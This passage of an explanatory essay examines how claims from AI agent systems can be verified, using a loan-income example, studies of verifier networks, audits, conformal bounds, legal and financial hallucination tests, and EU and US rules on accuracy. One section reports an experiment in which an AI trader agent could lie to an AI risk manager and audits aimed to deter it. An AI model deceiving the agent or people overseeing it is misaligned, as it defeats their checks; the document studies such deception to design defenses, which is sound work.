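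A reader is better off knowing that the library is fictional. But the reviewers mainly followed their instructions, and the score doesn't measure whether the content is true. Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge this. For a lender, the equivalent would be a letter saying that the income of 4,000 "may be inaccurate", which is honest but doesn't settle whether to grant the loan. To establish the income, the pipeline would need a reviewer with access to payroll data.

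### Verifiers that never certify a false claim

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) offers a stronger argument for several agents. It adapts the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct missing parts of a message. In the model, agents judge small claims, and verifiers check whether groups of claims are consistent with each other. The model allows any agent or verifier to abstain, but none ever certifies something false.

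Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. One agent examines each step:

1. The agents for steps 1 and 2 correctly report that their steps are valid. The agents for steps 3 and 4 abstain.
2. A verifier checks steps 1 and 4 together, and they pass. Step 4 must therefore be valid.
3. Another verifier checks steps 1, 2 and 3 together, and they fail. Since steps 1 and 2 are valid, step 3 must contain the error.

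The group has found a mistake that no single agent identified. If the agent for step 2 had also abstained, the failed check couldn't have shown whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong. This kind of failure is safe because the system leaves both steps unresolved and doesn't assert anything false.

The theory predicts how many claims will stay unresolved in a large network. It also shows that abstaining agents, failed verifiers and lost messages are separate problems, so a designer can't treat them as a single error rate. For example, adding more agents may not help if the verifiers keep timing out. The theory addresses coverage but not residual error, which it assumes is zero.

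One confident mistake can break the method. Suppose the agent for step 3 wrongly reports that its step is valid, and the agent for step 2 abstains. The check of steps 1, 2 and 3 still fails, and the same rule now marks step 2 as invalid, although it is correct. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory does not cover confidently wrong messages or correlated failures.

The assumption that a verifier never approves a false claim is reasonable when the verifier is a proof checker. One example is Hilbert, a system of four cooperating roles built around the proof checker Lean, which solved 99.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems. Lean doesn't learn from the models' training data, so it isn't prone to the mistakes they commonly make. A lender can check the division and the comparison with the limit this reliably, but it has no verifier that is certain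 to reject every false income figure.

### Paying for occasional audits

When a receiver can't be certain that claims are true, it can check some of them and penalise false ones. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a trader who proposes trades and a risk manager who approves or rejects them. The trader attaches a short explanation and up to four checkable claims, for example that the risk is within the limit. The manager audits some proposals, and each audit has a cost.

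Suppose the trader gains V if a bad trade gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it. Ignoring any extra cost of writing the false report, lying has no expected benefit when the probability of detection is at least V/(V + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the manager has to catch at least one lie in three.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 played both the trader and the manager. The manager approved at most about 9% of borderline trades that obeyed the rules when the trader attached no claims, and more than 96% when it did. The experiment's design accounts for part of this gap, because the manager's rules required it to reject unclear proposals without checkable claims.

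The evidence that audits deter lying is weaker. In the tests shown in the table, the manager audited 30% of proposals, so the chance of detection couldn't exceed 30%.

| Gain from a bad trade | Loss if caught | Detection rate needed | Approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Under the paper's condition, lying should have been worthwhile in the first two rows, yet bad approvals remained rare. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, they stayed below 1% even without audits. GPT-4.1 may simply tend not to lie in this setting, and another model or prompt might produce different results. Bańka and Chudziak also found that checking one random claim was about as safe as checking all four. But none of the one-claim audits failed, compared with 26% of the full ones, perhaps because some inconsistencies appear only when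 the manager compares several claims.

The model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. A lender would therefore have to contact the employer, because comparing the agent's figure with a forged slip would only confirm the 4,000. Penalties also work only on a party that knows it is lying, so they might deter a broker who submits forged slips but not an agent that copies one without detecting the forgery.

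## Measuring the errors that proofs leave

A lender that contacts employers about a sample of its files deters fraud and also learns how often its system accepts a false income. No proof can supply that rate, and the bound that adds up failure rates requires a measured rate for most of its terms.

### How to estimate residual error

An assessor can estimate residual error in four steps:

1. Draw accepted claims at random from the system's real work, or from cases as close to it as possible.
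2. Establish the truth of each claim from a source the system didn't use. For an income, that could be the employer or the tax office. Comparing the figure with the pay slip would measure only whether the system is source-faithful.
3. Count the false claims and calculate the highest error rate that fits the count.
4. Report that rate together with coverage.

Test questions can be much easier than real ones. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems that retrieve legal passages and then write an answer. On benchmark questions about a civil code, 8.3% of the answers from one GPT-5 system contained at least one unsupported claim. When an outside legal expert wrote 71 questions about the same code, 33.8% of the system's answers did. These rates are rough, because the paper also reports a stricter measure that should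 never exceed the ordinary one but sometimes does.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. When the same system answered benchmark questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. But 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim, because an answer made about 18 claims on average. A vendor could truthfully quote either rate, but a lender whose decision depends on every figure in a file needs the rate per file.

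### How many clean cases are enough

EG-VAR answered all 120 questions correctly, but its true error rate could still be about 2.5%, even if the questions were a random sample of real ones. If a system is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets n independent cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2.5% and n at 120, that chance is about 5%, so statisticians would usually rule out only higher error rates, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a quick estimate of this limit.

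| Accepted cases checked | Errors found | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |

To support a claim that a system's error rate is under 0.1%, a vendor needs about 3,000 cases without a single error. Only accepted cases count, so if the system abstains on 85% of files, the vendor has to run 20,000 to get 3,000. The cases also have to be independent. If one employer's payroll office supplied all 3,000 pay slips, the test is weak evidence of accuracy on other employers' slips.

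The people who establish the truth also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm one false income in every 500 files, they can't show that the system's error rate is below one in 1,000.

### HALO's six layers

HALO, the platform from Răduță and colleagues at FlowX.AI, shows how a vendor can argue for a low error rate without measuring it. The design has six layers:

1. **Grounded generation.** The agent answers from approved documents that it retrieves, and not from the model's memory.
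2. **Constrained execution.** The workflow moves through fixed states, with limits on tool calls and model calls.
3. **Multi-signal verification.** Software compares extracted values with the source document, and a second language model judges whether the documents support the output.
4. **Calibrated abstention.** If the scores are too low, the system withholds the answer, searches again or passes the case to a person.
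5. **Traceability.** A log records every retrieval, tool call and model call.
6. **Continuous oversight.** Software watches for falling quality and tries out repairs, first on stored test cases and then on a small share of live traffic.

A system can compare a single extracted amount with its source by calculating a weighted score. It adds 0.30 if the exact number appears in the document, 0.40 if the number appears beside the expected label, 0.15 if the format is valid and 0.15 if the size is plausible. Suppose the pay slip in the loan example shows 3,400 and the agent reports 4,000. Only the format and size checks pass, so the score is 0.30 and the system withholds the figure. If 4,000 appears elsewhere on the slip, perhaps as a tax allowance, the score is 0.60. If the slip is forged to show 4,000 as monthly pay, the score is 1.00.

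### Whether the layers' misses multiply

According to Răduță and colleagues, the share of hallucinations that escape is the product of the layers' miss rates. If two checks each miss 5% of hallucinations and fail independently, only 0.25% would get through.

Some layers can't contribute to the product. A log doesn't stop a false answer from going out, and oversight acts only after quality has dropped. The checks that act in time share a weakness because they all compare the answer with the same documents.

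*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) provides figures for testing the assumption of independence. Each of 5,314 items contained a passage from a US court opinion and several holdings, which are short statements of what a court decided. The model had to pick the holding the passage cited. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

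Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of the items in the final comparison. A much cheaper model, pplx-decider, did so in about 26%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in fewer than 5% of items, and they would pick the same wrong holding even less often. But when Demir accepted only answers on which the two models agreed, 9.4% of items still ended in a wrong citation. The second model was worth adding, since it nearly halved the errors and raised the cost by about 1%. It also made more work for staff, because the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

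### What HALO's test measured

Răduță and colleagues tested two signals from the verification layer, source matching and the model judge. They used 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people had marked every passage that the source contradicted or didn't support. The responses came from older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 34.9% contained at least one hallucination. They ran the test on a small program written for it, not on FlowX.AI's product.

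The main measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a check gives a worse score to a randomly chosen hallucinated response than to a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Source matching | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 |
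| Average of source matching and the Claude judge | 0.841 |
| Average of source matching and the GPT judge | 0.837 |

The model judges did far better than source matching, and averaging a judge's score with the source-matching score didn't improve on the judge alone. This is awkward for an architecture whose most distinctive part is supposed to be its deterministic checks. Răduță and colleagues report the result openly and suggest a better way of combining the scores, such as withholding a response if either check fails, but they haven't tested it yet. They also take the two judges' similar scores as a sign that the choice of model hardly matters. But judges with the same average score can miss the same hallucinations or different ones, and a designer who wants to use both needs to know which.

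The paper calls source matching strong for responses written from structured records, where it had an F1 score of 0.776 on 900 responses. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. But the published figures imply that about 64% of these responses contained a hallucination, so flagging every response would have scored 0.78. They also imply that source matching flagged roughly 840 of the 900.

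Răduță and colleagues also used source matching to decide which responses to withhold. Without abstention, 65.1% of responses were free of hallucinations. Withholding the worst-scoring fifth raised this to 67.4%, and withholding half raised it to 76.0%, so nearly a quarter of the remaining responses still contained hallucinations. The researchers don't report the same calculation for the judges, which would probably have done better.

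No test covers the six layers together. The paper's example of an insurer whose agent improves after a repair is invented, and in it the repaired agent still has a hallucination rate of 8% on 50 test cases. Even if the agent had produced no hallucinations in those 50 cases, its true rate could still be about 6%.

Răduță and colleagues interpret "zero hallucination" as containment, and they state that the test doesn't establish any particular error rate in production. A buyer should give that limitation more weight than the paper's title.

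### Setting a threshold with a statistical bound

Abstention becomes a statistical guarantee only if the threshold comes from a procedure that limits the error rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes such a procedure. Suppose a lender wants at most 2% of accepted claims to be false, and tolerates a 10% risk that the procedure misleads it:

1. The lender collects past claims and establishes which of them are true. The system gives each a reliability score between 0 and 1.
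2. The lender starts with a very strict threshold, so that only claims with the highest scores count as accepted.
3. It calculates the share of false claims among those accepted and adds a margin, because a sample can look better than the whole by luck.
4. If the total is at most 2%, the lender lowers the threshold a little and repeats the calculation. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.
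5. In use, the system asserts claims that reach the threshold and abstains on the rest.

If new claims come from the same population as the past ones, there is at most a 10% chance that more than 2% of accepted claims are false in the long run. The result holds for any scoring method, though a poor one makes the system abstain more.

The size of the margin can decide whether a threshold passes. The simplest formula, with δ for the tolerated risk and n for the number of accepted claims, is:

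margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

If 20 of 2,000 accepted claims are false, the observed rate is 1% and the margin is 2.7%, for a total of 3.7%, which is over the limit. A second formula, the empirical Bernstein bound, gives a total of 1.9% for the same data because it accounts for how little the results vary when errors are rare. With that total, the threshold passes. Both formulas are valid, and the lender loses nothing by choosing the second if it does so before seeing the data.

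Kotte tried these methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset and score, using open models that are now old. At strict limits, the simple formula certified 51 combinations, the Bernstein bound certified 72, and a newer method based on betting certified 80. The main obstacle was that the models made too many errors.

One can calculate in advance the minimum share of claims a system must refuse. If a share μ of its draft claims is false and the limit on false claims among those it releases is α, it must refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its drafts, because even a perfect check can do no better than refuse only false claims. With 10% false drafts and a limit of 2%, that is about 8%. By this formula, a perfect check could have reached 76% accuracy on the HALO test by refusing 14% of the responses, while source matching had to refuse 50%.

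*Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) applies this kind of calibration to groups of agents that check facts. The method lowers the score when the agents disagree about the facts, then calibrates a threshold that limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted. At a limit of 2%, it accepted 71.7% of true claims (its recall), compared with 47.4% for simpler methods.

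Both figures come with the same 2% limit, so the better score improves coverage. A lender would still have to handle more than a quarter of the true claims in some other way. The penalty for disagreement can't help when every agent reads 4,000 on the same forged slip. Calibration can help if the lender found out that slips among the past cases were forged, because those slips then count as errors and push the threshold up.

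In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a guarantee that a system answers at least a set share of cases and that at most a set share of those answers is wrong. If the system can't certify both the coverage and the error rate, it reports that it can't.

Certifying both proved hard when the cases in use differed from the calibration cases. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version given the exact difference certified 583, while a version that had to estimate it, as a real operator would, certified 8. Neither issued a false certificate. When Liu and colleagues calibrated the method on questions about Wikipedia articles and then applied it to questions about news stories, it certified nothing, which is better for a regulated firm than a certificate that doesn't hold.

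### What voids the bound

The bound no longer applies if the cases change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the limit. The system exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers, and adjusting the threshold after each case didn't help. A lender's cases change when it starts to accept self-employed applicants or when applicants learn which documents get through. Replacing the model changes the scores, so the lender has to calibrate again.

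The bound covers only the errors that the labels identify. If the lender decides which past incomes were true by looking at the pay slips, every forged slip counts as correct. The calibrated limit then applies to the rate of misread slips, not the rate of false incomes. Random labelling mistakes also matter when the limit is strict. If reviewers mistakenly pass false claims that make up 1% of all accepted claims, a measured error rate of 2% is really 3%.

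A bound on the average error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 9 of 900 accepted files from employees are wrong, as are 11 of 100 from self-employed applicants. The overall error rate is 2%, but the rate for the self-employed is 11%. A lender that wants a limit for each group needs enough labelled cases from each. If a test of 3,000 files finds no errors but includes only 150 files from self-employed applicants, their error rate could still be as high as 2%.

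Many systems choose a threshold on test data without any such bound. Răduță and colleagues set theirs to maximize the F1 score. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on separate data, and states that this isn't a formal guarantee. An assessor should ask a vendor what error limit the threshold enforces, and with what confidence.

### Tests of legal research tools

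Legal research provides the best evidence of how well such promises hold up in professional use, because vendors made strong claims early and outsiders tested them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) evaluated three commercial tools on more than 200 questions. All three retrieved legal documents before answering, and LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

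The researchers registered their questions in advance and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Incomplete answers were refusals or answers without proper sources. The last column of the table shows the approximate share of hallucinated answers after excluding incomplete ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
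|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate across all questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers that nearly half of them were wrong. A buyer who compared only the overall rates would have judged the two tools equally reliable.

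Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a lender's receipt of the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as a return of part of the loan money, and cited a real Supreme Court case that held the opposite. Software that checks whether a citation is real would have passed this answer. LexisNexis could argue that its promise was true if "hallucination-free" meant only that the linked cases exist.

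Grading such answers takes judgment. When a fourth evaluator independently regraded 48 of them, the new grades matched the originals 85.4% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show that the tools were far from free of hallucinations, but too low to measure an error rate of 1%.

These results are out of date because the tests ran from March to May 2024 and the vendors have since released new products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the CoCounsel release of August 2025.

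Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested a later group of products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) on 200 legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. On a combined score that also covered sources and presentation, they scored 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for practising lawyers working without generative AI. Graders could award partial marks, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was false.

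The comparison with lawyers is useful because a lender or law firm that rejects an AI system goes back to people, who also make mistakes. An assessor should measure the existing process in the same way as the AI system. The lawyers had fewer answers that scored zero, however, so their errors may have been milder.

Vendors could withdraw from the study before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Buyers therefore can't use the results to tell whether the best-known tools have improved since 2024.

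Newer models still make these errors. Demir cites a 2026 study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. In Demir's own test in October 2026, six low-cost general models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items where none was right. The most cautious model, which was built to return probabilities for fixed options, picked one in 30% of those items, but it abstained on 26% of the items that had a right answer. Demir ran the general models at low reasoning settings, so stronger models at higher settings may do better.

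A search tool that can't find the right case should report that it found nothing. According to Demir, a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

### FinGround in finance

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks answers about company filings. It splits each answer into individual claims and sorts them into six types, including numbers, dates and calculated values. For a calculated value, it identifies the formula, finds the inputs in the filing's tables and repeats the calculation. It then rewrites unsupported claims and adds a citation to the exact table cell.

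On the FinQA benchmark, 18.6% of GPT-4o's claims were unsupported when it reasoned step by step, compared with 3.6% of FinGround's. The share of questions answered correctly rose only from 73.4% to 75.1%, so removing unsupported claims evidently does not ensure a right answer. Across the benchmarks, 94.7% of the claims that FinGround classified as supported were accurate, and about 5% were inaccurate.

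The small model that detects hallucinations caught 90.2% of them in a test set of 1,200 answers. When a false number was within 5% of the true one, it caught only 71.4%. Such small errors can change a loan decision. An applicant who earns 3,700 and pays 1,600 towards debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 43.2%, which exceeds the 43% limit. If an agent reports an income of 3,750, the ratio is 42.7% and the applicant passes. FinGround also tolerates a difference of 0.5% when it repeats a calculation, so it would accept "43.0%" for a true ratio of 43.2%.

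Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts at one financial firm asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. Twenty of the 24 rated the system at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability. Analysts found citations to single table cells especially helpful because they could check a figure in seconds.

The analysts reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, more than half of them involving calculations. Guo and colleagues give the miss rate as 3.8%, but 27 is only 1.5% of 1,847, and they don't explain which total they used. The true number of misses is also unknown, because nobody checked all the answers independently and the analysts could report only the errors they noticed. Guo and colleagues present the pilot as a guide to design rather than a precise measurement.

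They also warn that "supported" means only that a claim is faithful to its source, and that analysts who come to trust the system may check less. A firm can test for this by planting a few known errors in live work and counting how many its staff catch.

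## What regulators and courts require, and how accuracy may be claimed

A lender that has measured its system's error rate still needs to know whether the law accepts that rate. Rules about systems mostly require a sound process and someone in charge, and they tolerate some errors. Rules about statements, such as court filings or letters to customers, are often stricter and can hold a person or firm responsible for a false statement regardless of what software produced it.

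### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The three agents in the loan example would very probably count as high-risk if a lender used them in the EU.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy for its purpose and to keep performing consistently. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must state the accuracy level and its method of measurement in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure, so an accuracy of 97% could be lawful for one purpose and too low for another. Article 9 requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that some risk will remain.

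Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the firm using the system must each keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. The logs must help people notice risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't require cryptographic signatures on them. The firm must also assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence and authority.

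These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry's association, Leaseurope. A vendor that advertises compliance with Article 15 in late 2026 is therefore describing preparations for a future duty.

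The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires firms to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct errors. The false income of 4,000 is personal data, so a lender that learns of the error has to correct it.

Li, Yi and Chen argue in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. They write that in law the word often means agreement with an up-to-date reference dataset, which is narrower than truth. They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which users become less careful when a system seems more accurate. This is a good reason to combine a stated accuracy level with human oversight, though it doesn't make the figure less useful.

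### Trading and banking in the United States

The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of doing so. The controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits and reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

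Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule. In August 2012, faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million in 2013 for missing safeguards and poor procedures, and didn't treat the faulty orders alone as proof of a violation. Rashie presents the rule as a response to failures including Knight's, but the SEC had adopted it two years earlier, in 2010.

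FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, said in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, with named supervisors. Rule 2210 is stricter and forbids false or misleading statements to the public. A firm could therefore supervise its chatbot reasonably and still be held responsible for a false statement it sends to a customer.

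The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk for banks on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rescinded its matching bulletin the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are changing so fast. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. In the loan example, it would cover neither the agents nor the software that compares the ratio with the limit.

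The guidance isn't binding either. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Its principles are still useful for judging an agent system. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes and having the model challenged by independent experts with enough standing to get it changed. It applies the same principles to vendor products. It also warns that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for certainty.

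The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, covers part of what the April guidance left out. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

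According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may name accountable executives and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events matters because a low average error rate can hide a few very damaging mistakes. The framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged and creates no enforceable standards. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

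State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the supervisors' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

US credit law does require truth on one point, the reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitle the applicant to the specific main reasons, and the official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender has all the facts it needs to do this because the reasons are about its own decision.

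### AI evidence in drug submissions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its approach to AI in drug submissions in a draft guidance of January 2025. It asks whether a model is credible for one particular use, and credibility here means trust based on evidence of the model's performance. A company works through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's exact role in answering it.
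3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

The FDA illustrates the third step with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the model needs strong supporting evidence. In the other, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. An underfilled vial could also harm a patient, but the manufacturer independently measures samples before release, which reduces the model's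 influence and therefore the risk.

Applied to the loan example, this scheme would require more evidence of accuracy if the agents' verdict alone decides the loan than if an employee confirms every income with the employer. Many vendors sell AI that only helps to write submissions, and the draft doesn't cover this use as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A person is still responsible for the text, because the application form requires a signatory to certify that the information is true and accurate to the best of their knowledge.

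The table sorts these rules by what they demand.

| Rule or guidance | True statements | Stated accuracy level | Sound process | Responsible person | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Yes, set by the provider | Yes | Yes, for oversight | Not yet |
| US market access rule | No | No | Yes | Yes, the chief executive | Yes |
| FINRA rules | Yes, to the public | No | Yes | Yes, named supervisors | Yes |
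| US model risk guidance | No | No | Recommended | Recommended | No, and it excludes agents |
| OCC examiner framework | No | No | Suggested | Suggested | No |
| FDA draft guidance | No | Depends on the use | Recommended | Yes, under the application form | No, except the form |

### Whether the rules demand mathematical certainty

Rashie argues that only mathematical certainty can satisfy financial regulators. The market access rule requires a broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of its safeguards. Rashie reasons that a broker using a filter based on a language model would fail this requirement even if the filter blocked 99.9% of forbidden trades, because the broker couldn't guarantee that it would block them all.

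This misreads the requirement, which concerns who controls the safeguards. A broker can't leave them under the control of the customer whose orders they are supposed to check. A firm can have exclusive control of an imperfect filter, but not of any filter, even a perfect one, whose rules a vendor can change without asking. The words "reasonably designed" also allow for errors that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented. Rashie's other main banking authority is a 2011 OCC bulletin, which the agency rescinded in April 2026.

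The argument is stronger for simple numerical limits. If a firm caps orders at $5 million, a line of ordinary code can stop every order whose recorded value is higher. If the firm instead used a language model that let through one oversized order in a thousand, it would struggle to show that its control was reasonable. But this reasoning depends on certainty being easy to achieve. Nobody can offer a lender the same certainty about what an applicant earns, so the rules can't sensibly require it.

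### Whether a regulator needs proofs and logs

One could also argue the opposite, that regulators have no use for proofs and logs because they hold people responsible for results. A judge who can't find a cited case in the law reports knows something is wrong without a Lean file, and a signed log doesn't help a customer who got a false answer.

That is right about a single false statement, but regulators also judge the process behind thousands of statements, and they need records to do so. The AI Act requires logs, the market access rule requires documented controls, and the OCC's framework has separate components for testing and for documentation. Unlike testing, a proof can remove the need to recalculate a sample of ratios. If a checker has proved that every approved file meets the 43% limit on its recorded figures, an examiner can spend that time checking where the figures came from.

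Records also matter when a firm has to show that it took reasonable care. A log could help the lender by showing that it queried the payroll system two days before the decision. But it could also hurt the lender's case if it shows that an employee dismissed the system's warning that the pay slip was suspicious.

### Penalties for overstated accuracy

Authorities have mostly used ordinary consumer law to police accuracy claims. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given it patient data to summarise. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

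Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertises such a rate, it will either explain what the rate means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

To show that the severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000, someone with medical knowledge would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, by the rule of three from the previous section. The definition of "severe" matters just as much, because a company can lower the rate by counting fewer errors as severe.

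The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases, all of which ended in settlements.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace human lawyers | The company never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000, notice to past subscribers, no such claims without evidence |
| Evolv (2024) | Its AI scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed weapons in schools and flagged ordinary school supplies | No unsupported claims, some schools could cancel their contracts |
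| IntelliVision (2024) | Its face recognition had zero gender or racial bias | The company lacked evidence for this | No such claims without competent testing |
| Workado (2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence, notice to customers |

Workado's detector is the closest parallel to an agent system. According to the FTC, its model was trained mainly on academic writing, but the company sold it for all kinds of text. A lender would make the same mistake if it tested its agents only on salaried applicants and then advertised the result as if it applied to all applicants.

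In December 2025 the FTC withdrew a 2024 consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order was about what customers might do with the tool, so withdrawing it is weak evidence that the agency has become more tolerant of false accuracy figures.

Under US consumer law, a claim is judged by how a reasonable buyer would understand it as a whole. This is a problem for vendors that define their terms narrowly, as FlowX.AI's researchers do with "zero hallucination". A buyer who sees only the headline will probably expect correct answers, and a careful definition further down the page may not correct that impression.

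### Who answers for a false statement

Courts have generally held the person who signed a document responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and stood by those cases when questioned. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI but expected them to check its output. Later cases have followed this pattern. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* that a federal appeals court reprimanded a Florida lawyer in July 2026 for briefs full of invented citations.

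Several Florida courts had responded by making lawyers disclose their use of AI. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these local requirements with a single statewide rule (*In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, 2026). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing, including a person without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer a chance to respond, a court can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

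The rule comes closer to requiring truth than anything in the table above. Signers vouch for the grounds of their case only "to the best of" their knowledge, but the new clause on citations has no such qualification. A lawyer who trusted a well-tested research tool has therefore still made a false representation if a cited case doesn't exist, although the court can consider the lawyer's care when choosing a sanction. Such a strict rule is workable because anyone can look up whether a case exists.

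It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case that doesn't support the argument. Mills advises lawyers to check for this too, and the tracker Demir cites shows how common the problem is.

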